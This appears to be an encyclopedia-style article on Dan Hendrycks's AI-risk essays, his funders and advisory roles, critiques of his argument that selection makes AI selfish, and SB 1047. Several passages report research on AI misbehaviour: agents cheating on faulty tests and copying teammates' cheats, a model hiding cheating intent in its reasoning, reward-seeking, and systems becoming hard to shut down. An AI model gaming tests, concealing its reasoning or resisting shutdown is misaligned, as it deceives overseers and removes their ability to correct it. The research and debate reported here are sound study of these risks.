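# Dan Hendrycks's public essays and commentary on AI risk

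## Who Dan Hendrycks is and where his essays appeared

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, and writes about the dangers of AI for readers outside the field. In his essays, he argues that AI systems could replace humans because competition rewards whoever delegates the most to them. He also argues that AI companies need rules from outside, since the same competition punishes any company that holds back alone, and that states should deter one another from racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

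Two more terms come up throughout. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. The worry is that each generation would speed up the next. An AI race is competition between companies or states to build or deploy the most capable AI first.

Hendrycks received his doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 2022, by which time his work was already widely used in the field. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel introduced GELU, an activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each artificial neuron passes on its input. GELU multiplies an input x by Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly nothing. The language models BERT and GPT both used it. He was also the main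 author of the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects that became a common way to measure language models. He later created a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

Hendrycks's benchmarks help to explain the urgency of his essays. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he recalls that AI systems could at first barely do arithmetic, and that by 2024 they had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He concludes that both the capabilities and the risks can change very quickly. He is well placed to judge how fast capabilities change because he keeps having to build harder tests, but the claim about risks needs an argument, which he tries to give in the essays.

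He founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS does technical research, runs a computing cluster for other safety researchers and campaigns on policy. It also has a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the systems in question. To be acceptable to so many people, the statement had to leave out how AI might cause extinction. Hendrycks's first essay in TIME, published the next day, offered one account of how this could happen.

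### The essays and their outlets

TIME's author page for Dan Hendrycks lists three essays, and his page at AI Frontiers, the online magazine he edits, lists five. He was also the fourth of six authors on *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy. AI Frontiers dates only the most recent of its five essays, but its page seems to run from newest to oldest, and the table reverses that order.

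| Date | Outlet | Essay | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | TIME | *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* | As AI systems gain autonomy, they will gain control over the decisions that shape society. |
| 5 December 2023 | Tech Policy Press | *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* | Safety standards for the most capable AI should be mandatory. |
| 27 August 2024 | TIME | *In Support of California's AI Bill* | California should pass SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. |
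| 6 March 2025 | TIME | *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (with Eric Schmidt) | Superintelligence is a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. |
| Undated | AI Frontiers | *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* | AI models now give expert help with laboratory work on viruses. |
| Undated | AI Frontiers | *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* | A leading method for understanding AI rests on a false assumption. |
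| Undated | AI Frontiers | *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, his proposal for deterrence between states, survives its critics. |
| Undated | AI Frontiers | *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents* | AI agents need identities and standards that make them accountable. |
| 9 September 2026 | AI Frontiers | *Suicidal Compassion* | Utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. |

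TIME is independent of Hendrycks, so its editors could have rejected any of his three essays there. This is a fairly weak check, because all three ran in the Ideas section, which publishes opinion, and opinion editors consider whether a case is worth hearing more than whether it is correct. AI Frontiers is an even weaker check on his writing, since he is its editor-in-chief and CAIS funds it, as the magazine discloses beside his essays. His five pieces there are best read as something close to CAIS position papers, especially *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in which he answers his critics in a magazine he controls.

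Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also credits Hendrycks as a contributor, but *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) is a podcast interview about the superintelligence paper, not an essay. He also co-writes CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter, which summarises the news for readers with no technical background. A typical issue, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covers a researcher who left Anthropic over fears of extinction, along with OpenAI's release of a new model.

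The Tech Policy Press essay is the most specific of the nine about what companies should do. Barrett and colleagues start with the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made by late 2023. They take the leadership crisis at OpenAI that autumn as a sign of how fragile such promises are when they depend on the goodwill of executives. They ask for safety standards, a law making them mandatory, and regulators with the power and money to enforce them. Their own draft standard has nine minimum practices. For example, a developer should decide in advance what level of risk it will not accept, have outsiders and staff attack the system to find dangerous capabilities, and review these checks before each decision to proceed with a major stage of development.

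The team then tested the draft on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each practice, they graded the developer's performance high, medium or low, or marked it unclear where they lacked information. They acknowledge that they used only public documents and judged the models after the fact. The exercise therefore illustrates what the standard would require, but doesn't prove that following it makes a model safe. Because the paper has six authors, it is also imperfect evidence of Hendrycks's own views. But he made the same basic demand in his Schmidt Sciences interview, where his first suggestion to policymakers was to require companies to keep their voluntary commitments.

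One of Hendrycks's essays is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. According to AI Frontiers' summary, he argues that years of this work have given no insight into how AI systems behave, and he blames a flawed founding assumption.

Hendrycks has a stake in the debate over mechanistic interpretability, since his own research programme, representation engineering, is a rival to it. In the interview he contrasts representation engineering with the usual way of making a model safe, which is to train it on its outputs by penalising bad answers and reinforcing good ones, then repeating this with a large collection of known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In representation engineering, the researcher instead looks inside the model for the pattern of activity that corresponds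 to a concept such as harmfulness, then attaches a "circuit breaker" that stops the model whenever the pattern appears. If this works, nobody needs a list of every possible jailbreak, because the breaker responds to harmful content regardless of which jailbreak produced it. Hendrycks therefore thinks it is worth looking inside neural networks, but he disagrees with mechanistic interpretability researchers about the level at which to look.

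*We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents* is about AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It argues that society is not ready for a flood of these agents and calls for new protocols and standards, including an "Agent ID", to make them accountable to the legal and financial systems. In the interview, Hendrycks adds that an agent should exercise reasonable care, meaning that it should not foreseeably cause harm. He counts as harm anything that would get the agent in trouble in a civil or criminal court. This duty would be hard to enforce without a way to identify agents, and identifying them does little good if they have no duty to meet.

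### Funders and advisory roles

Critics have first targeted his funding. By one critic's count, CAIS received $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, two funders with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The same critic complains that Hendrycks denies being an effective altruist when reporters ask, although the movement's ideas have influenced him since his first year at university. The donations show that people in the movement thought his work worth funding, but they are weak evidence that he writes to please them, because his September 2026 essay attacks utilitarianism, a moral theory many effective altruists hold.

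Hendrycks also has a less familiar connection to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, gave Hendrycks an early-career fellowship in 2023. Two years later, Schmidt and Hendrycks co-wrote the superintelligence paper and the accompanying TIME essay. The paper's third author, Alexandr Wang, was then running Scale AI, which Hendrycks was advising.

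The advisory roles have drawn more attention than the grants. Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a Singapore government page, describes the role as independent, with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which by his own account in Fortune (2024) paid him $12 a year. Such salaries are too small to sway an adviser, but closeness to a company or its owner could still make an adviser go easy on it. Fortune described Hendrycks as close to Musk and noted that his appointment might help Scale AI strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration.

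Wolfshead Online, a small and hostile blog, calls him a self-appointed arbiter of AI safety who created an institution and then claimed the authority that came with it. It also objects that he has never built AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with his work on GELU, a component of some of the best-known models of the past decade. His role at xAI raises the more serious question of whether he could be as hard on his own client as on the rest of the industry.

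Hendrycks defended his role as an adviser to xAI early on, telling TIME in September 2023 that Musk, at their first meeting, "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". He expected Musk's resources to make xAI a top-tier company in any case, and preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. That is a reasonable bet for a safety researcher, but it does not reassure readers of his essays, who cannot know what he holds back to keep his access.

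Hendrycks had given up his advisory roles by November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. On the same panel, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. That day, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also announced the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on one of xAI's competitors. Promoting that statement while advising a rival would have been awkward. His earlier essays, however, date from the years when he held the advisory roles. For example, when he argued for SB 1047 in August 2024, he was advising Musk's company, Musk supported the bill, and the CAIS Action Fund was one of its sponsors.

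### Press profiles and his estimates of the odds

The Boston Globe published the first long newspaper profile of Hendrycks in July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. In *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, Scharfenberg described him as someone who had explained how the technology could go wrong and now had to work out how to make it right. According to the headline, he was not sure he would succeed.

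Two months later, TIME put him on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. That profile included more of his views on competition. He said the most dangerous race would not be between companies, and he called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction". He expected militaries to see what powerful AI meant for national security and start competing over it. Eighteen months later, he and Schmidt wrote about competition between states in their TIME essay. His November 2026 campaign against a single company is harder to reconcile with his remark about corporate labs.

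Reporters often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. Commentators attribute a 2023 figure of more than 80% to Hendrycks. The figure deserves little weight by itself because it is reported second-hand and because the answer depends heavily on whether "doom" means that everyone dies or that humans permanently lose control.

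He was more careful in the Schmidt Sciences interview, which must be later because it mentions events of 2024. Asked about mass automation or extinction within twenty years, he gave no number. He thought mass automation by then was "more likely than not" and that humans probably would not have control over all influential AI systems. He did not commit himself on extinction, and instead asked whether automating the entire economy and leaving every important decision to AI would already count as human disempowerment. He added that if people began to grant AI systems rights, humans "wouldn't be running the show". Someone who counts that outcome as doom could give a very high probability of doom without expecting anyone to be killed.

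## The argument that AI could replace humans

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) asks the reader to imagine a chief executive with a new AI assistant. At first the assistant drafts emails and suggests purchases. It soon does both better than the staff, so the chief executive lets it manage the whole inbox and later spend from the company's bank accounts. After months without an error, the company checks its work less often and gives it more open-ended assignments, such as planning a marketing campaign or designing the next product in a line. Companies that restrict their AI systems fall behind, which is a reason to delegate still more. Eventually the chief executive is in charge only in name, autonomous AI companies run the economy, and people realise too late that they have lost control.

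Nobody in the story wants this outcome, and each step makes sense given what rivals are doing. But the story assumes that the assistant works for months without a mistake. A company that trusted an unreliable system with its bank accounts would lose money, so delegating too early is also a competitive disadvantage. This could slow the handover but wouldn't stop it if the systems kept getting more reliable.

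The story explains how AI systems might gain power, but not what they would do with it. For this, Hendrycks draws on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who proposed that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions are met: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics to later generations, and the fittest variants spread more successfully. These conditions do not require genes or living things. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies offer many different models, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly.

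Hendrycks's example is the recommendation algorithm, the software that decides what a social media or streaming service shows each user next. People at the platforms select algorithms for screen time, keeping and refining those that hold attention and discontinuing those that don't. This also favors addictiveness, because algorithms that hook people produce more screen time. A platform that refuses to use addictive methods loses out to those that do. The mechanism is easy to follow, but Hendrycks gives no evidence for his claim that it has done massive harm to society.

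Hendrycks thinks selection of this kind would make AI systems selfish, hard to control and hard to turn off. He observes that researchers once spoke of "designing" AI and now speak of "steering" it, because they understand what goes into a neural network much better than how it reaches its output. A system might be hard to turn off because it belongs to a hostile country or because a power grid depends on it. People would also tend to choose systems they are less likely to switch off, so the trait would spread.

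Hendrycks's argument depends mostly on his concept of selfishness. He calls conduct selfish if it spreads an AI system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it, so an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless has behaved selfishly. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his co-authors define selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. They count even an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors as selfish.

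The TIME essay moves quickly from the claim that the fittest variants spread to the claim that selfish ones do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the longer paper behind the essay, fills in the missing step. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it does better whenever an undetected crime would benefit it. Over many generations, agents with weaker constraints become more common, even if no company intended to build an agent that breaks the law. This reasoning fails if agents are caught often enough to lose more from their extra options than they gain.

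Evolution can also produce cooperation. Animals help their relatives and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect humans from far more capable AI systems.

### Objections from Cowen, Boudry and Friederich

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked for a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many, he wrote, and he questioned reaching such an extreme conclusion without one. He wanted any model to reflect that humans, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, in which an employer (the principal) ties the pay of whoever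 does the work (the agent) to the results. Economists know a good deal about how much effort such contracts can extract. Cowen noted that if AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

Cowen was right that verbal arguments can't settle a question about competing pressures. But he limits both of his points to the early stages, whereas Hendrycks mostly worries about what happens after people stop checking. A contract that pays by results also gives an agent a reason to fake the results unless the employer can measure them properly.

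In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent University and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen give the most detailed reply. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit their traits from only a few parents, change comes mostly in small steps, and nobody chooses which variants survive. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another, so a system can inherit traits from many predecessors, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, they decide which systems to build and release.

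Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. In biology, a species is domesticated to the extent that humans control its reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders rejected aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality, just as some people breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

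In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the case, Boudry (2025) argues that competition between companies need not undo this control, because a ruthless industry can make safe products if customers want them. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

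Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. According to Boudry and Friederich, he explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that selection occurs either way, but that the difference greatly affects which traits it favours. They are right about this, and the recommendation algorithms in Hendrycks's own TIME essay show why it matters what people select for.

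Hendrycks also raises the possibility that an AI that understood how humans were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, since a system must already be selfish before it has a motive to hide it. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively.

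Much of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich use it for a system that puts its own survival first, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks's definition also covers a docile system that people like so much that they give it their jobs and decisions. The domestication argument therefore does little to rebut Hendrycks's story of the chief executive, whose assistant never disobeys. It is a much better objection to his claim that AI systems will become deceptive and seek power.

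That claim depends partly on what buyers can see, because people can select against a trait only if they notice it. A plane crash is sudden and public, and everyone knows which airline was involved. The harm from an addictive feed builds up slowly, and users may not be able to tell it from enjoyment. This is why airlines became safer while, on Hendrycks's account, social media became more addictive.

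### Which way selection pushes

A made-up example shows how much a trait's spread depends on whether it helps or hurts the systems that have it. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are selfish and that they produce 10% more copies than the rest in each generation. The ratio of selfish to unselfish systems starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99. Selfish systems become the majority after 49 generations, when 1.1ⁿ first exceeds 99. If human rejection instead causes selfish systems to produce 5% fewer copies than the rest, the ratio is multiplied by 0.95 each generation, and after 49 generations fewer than one system in a thousand is selfish.

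Hendrycks puts great weight on the speed of AI evolution. Fruit flies can change noticeably in fewer than ten generations, and in the longer paper he imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a hundred generations an hour, the selfish systems in the example would take over in about half an hour, compared with half a century at one generation a year. But faster evolution would also eliminate an unfit trait sooner, so the dispute is over whether selfishness is an advantage or a disadvantage. In this example, people could remove or reverse the advantage without catching every selfish system. Withdrawing about 9% of the selfish systems in each generation would cancel their 10% advantage, and withdrawing about 14% would turn it into the 5% disadvantage.

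In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) have since built a formal model closer to what Cowen wanted. Copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a population that always pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The population that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule. Its lineage survives, although a copy that chooses with these probabilities is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for one that always pursues the task.

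In this model, agents that disregard the rules win out if the environment rewards only results, but not if it sometimes wipes out those who ignored the rules. Brennan and colleagues also found that agents can unlearn good conduct if later training rewards only the task, though more slowly after longer experience of a human environment. They point out that a badly designed environment would teach bad conduct just as effectively. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on what real environments reward, which we can't learn from an abstract model.

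### Experiments from 2026

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether bad conduct spreads among AI agents that work together. The paper describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but they could pass only by writing code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

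Cowen, Boudry and Friederich all expect human rejection to keep bad traits in check, and Vaid tested a version of this idea. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection helped far less than one might hope, probably because the record still showed other agents how to pass. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, in which a trait passes between members of the same generation instead of from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich cite it as a reason to consider AI evolution less Darwinian, but in Vaid's experiments it also helped cheating spread despite the reviewer.

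Other results are more reassuring. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, so buyers who cared about cheating could choose an honest model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

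In Vaid's experiments, the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) stayed fixed, so the experiments measured imitation, and no model left more descendants because it cheated. The experiments also had no customers, prices or competing companies, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

Training is closer to selection in the strict sense. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward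 for its own sake. A toy model in *Physics of RL* likewise implies that reward-seeking can start out rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

A simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to show how a trait can spread without anyone selecting it. Under the equation's simplest form, a trait's average level rises when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the simulation, reward takes the place of offspring. The simulated model had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The trait was not part of the reward formula, but it still became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative.

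This complicates the comparison with dog breeding. Developers choose the reward, so they are breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but they also get any trait that happens to come with a high score. Concealment can be one of those traits. Vaid cites earlier work in which developers penalised cheating in a model's written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Training produced the concealment, so the model didn't need a prior desire to protect itself, which weakens the charge of circularity.

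Evidence on reward-seeking in actual models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model increasingly sided with its grader over users or developers as training went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Even a consistent result would concern selection by a training score in a laboratory. Neither van der Weij's framework nor Vaid's experiments can show which traits customers and regulators would favour when choosing among finished products in a market.

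### Utilitarians inside AI companies

If AI systems are like domesticated animals, how they turn out depends heavily on what their breeders want. Boudry and Friederich assume that developers would weed out an AI that threatened its makers. But in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks argues that some people inside AI companies might, for moral reasons, accept AI replacing humans.

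Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. Humans have no special weight in this theory. If AI systems were sentient, their wellbeing would count equally, and if they could get much more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, the theory would imply giving the resources to them. Philosophers call this the "utility monster" problem, after an imaginary being so good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Hendrycks fears that AI could become such a being.

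Hendrycks draws on "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom rename the utility monster a "super-beneficiary". He quotes them as saying that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by such beings than in one with "life as we know it". This is a reason to replace humans only if total wellbeing is all that matters. By Hendrycks's own account, Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, but he is describing a future in which AI fills galaxies, and 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is ten million stars. He is more persuasive about the case where no compromise is possible, because someone who cared only about total wellbeing would then have to choose the AI systems.

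Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, to show that such views are common in the industry. Critch estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI would be a morally better successor and would improve the universe. He estimates that another 5% think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should accept going extinct, as most species do. Hendrycks links this smaller group to accelerationism, a movement that wants intelligence to grow as fast as possible. He considers utilitarians the greater danger because they are more numerous and can discuss their views openly, whereas an xAI employee who posted accelerationist opinions soon lost his job.

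These percentages are one researcher's estimates, and Hendrycks mentions no survey behind them. Critch's 10% is a poor measure of how common utilitarianism is. A person could think AI morally superior because it would be more honest or more just, without believing in maximising total wellbeing. The figure also covers AI professionals in general, while Hendrycks uses it to support a claim about the industry's leaders.

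Hendrycks's argument doesn't require the people involved to want human extinction, and he allows that perhaps none of them do. In his scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians at an AI company might see this as a permanent loss of future wellbeing and release an AI able to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction. As evidence that the idea has supporters, he quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Hendrycks also names Anthropic as the company with the most utilitarians. Two months later, CAIS launched the MisAnthropic Statement against the company.

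Hendrycks recommends that AI follow commonsense morality and proposes a theory called Eigenism to formalise it. A total utilitarian gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, while an Eigenist weights each individual's wellbeing by how closely connected that individual is to the person deciding, so a parent may care far more about their own child than about a stranger. Under Eigenism, people can give AI systems some moral consideration without letting AI replace them. This protection is limited, because someone who felt closer to an AI companion than to most people would have reason to favour the companion.

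Hendrycks also suggests that once AI can do most of the work of developing AI, and companies depend less on particular employees, the US government could "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats". He does not say how officials would identify such people, or why they should judge them by their moral theory when rules about releasing dangerous systems would apply to everyone, regardless of motive.

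Effective altruists discussed the essay in an online thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who posted it called the essay excellent and well informed but rejected its conclusions and its view of utilitarianism. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian could also want humans to stay in control, since AI systems might have no wellbeing or might mostly suffer. Another objection was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes a conclusion it leads to, and that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

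Eigenism was poorly received in the thread. One commenter asked whether letting closeness determine how much people matter would justify sexism or racism, since people often feel closer to those who resemble them. Hendrycks denies that Eigenism supports racism. But according to the commenter, the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined, which would be an odd result for a theory meant to capture common sense.

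Another commenter argued that anyone hoping for flourishing AI successors would still need to make AI safe first, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not aim at anyone's wellbeing. On that view, they have the same reason as Hendrycks to oppose a careless race. Someone else replied that a badly designed AI might still maximise its own wellbeing and wipe out humanity in the process.

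## The argument for outside rules on AI companies

If an AI company that is cautious on its own loses ground to competitors, a natural remedy is a rule that binds all of them. In 2024 Hendrycks campaigned for such a rule in California. The bill, SB 1047, came from state senator Scott Wiener, who had asked the CAIS Action Fund the previous winter for technical advice and co-sponsorship. Hendrycks was therefore a party to the bill when he defended it in TIME. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits much of the bill's detail and support to its three co-sponsors, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. According to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024), the backers also worried that a second Trump presidency would undo federal work on AI safety.

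### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $50 million training a model from scratch would have had none of the safety duties the bill placed on developers, however capable the model was.

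Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for danger. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or deploy it internally.

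From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours, and could not have punished employees who reported violations. The Attorney General could have sued developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or created an imminent danger to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

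### Hendrycks's case in TIME

Hendrycks's essay *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* appeared in TIME on 27 August 2024, the day before the State Assembly passed the bill. He argues that safety rules protect the AI industry itself, because a single disaster can destroy the public's trust in a technology. His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Regulators responded by overhauling safety standards, which made plants more expensive to run. On his account, this halted the expansion of nuclear power for 30 years and left the country more dependent on fossil fuels.

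The history of American reactor orders doesn't fit this account well. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but fewer than five a year from 1975 to 1978, as demand for electricity fell short of their forecasts and construction costs rose sharply. The boom in orders had ended before the accident, though the accident made a recovery less likely. The industry in 1979 also had a federal regulator and needed a licence for every reactor, far more than SB 1047 would have required of AI companies. Hendrycks concedes that nobody knows whether stricter rules would have averted the accident. So although Three Mile Island is good evidence that a disaster brings heavier regulation, it does little to show that light rules would prevent one.

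His other warning is social media. In 2010, 67% of American adults who used it thought its effect was mostly positive, whereas 64% of Americans now view it negatively. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers only users. A bigger problem with the example is that social media companies did very well despite the distrust, and Meta is still one of the most valuable companies in the world. An AI executive who cared only about profit might conclude that a company can do well with a bad reputation. Social media better supports another point in the essay, that companies rushing to dominate a new market neglect the harm they do to others.

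Hendrycks also lists industries where rules helped and credits bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration with making flying the safest form of transport. Boudry later used the same safety record to argue that fierce competition can produce safe products. Both can be right, because airlines compete under rules that apply to all of them.

According to the essay, the bill required no licences, punished no honest mistakes and let the Attorney General act only in extreme cases. The claim about licences is correct. The bill's standard was reasonable care, so it would have spared a careful developer who made a mistake but not necessarily a careless one who meant well. The large fines applied only to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, but the bill also let the Attorney General seek a court order against lesser violations.

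Hendrycks opens with Elon Musk's endorsement of the bill. He says that when he explained the bill to Musk, Musk asked to check the text himself and came out in favour the next day, whereas other executives waver and consult their PR teams. Hendrycks discloses that his organisation's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, but he doesn't mention that he was the safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, which readers needed to know to judge the anecdote.

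### The case against the bill

Two days later, TIME published the opposite view in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the online-course company Coursera. Ng mainly objects that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated particular uses. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. He prefers laws against specific harms, such as the bill against deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed that July.

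SB 1047, however, required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and it excluded harms from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Hendrycks worries mainly about an AI system that does harm without anyone directing it. The comparison to motors fits that worry less well than it fits misuse, because a motor can't build a bomb by itself.

Ng's argument about costs is stronger. Hendrycks had written that if the risks were fictitious, developers had no reason to fear liability. But they would have to pay for lawyers, tests and audits whether or not the risks were real. Ng expected these costs to discourage the release of open models, which anyone can download and which academics use for safety research. He also accused some makers of proprietary models of lobbying for regulation to hold back open-source competitors. That accusation fits the fight over SB 1047 poorly. According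 to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support.

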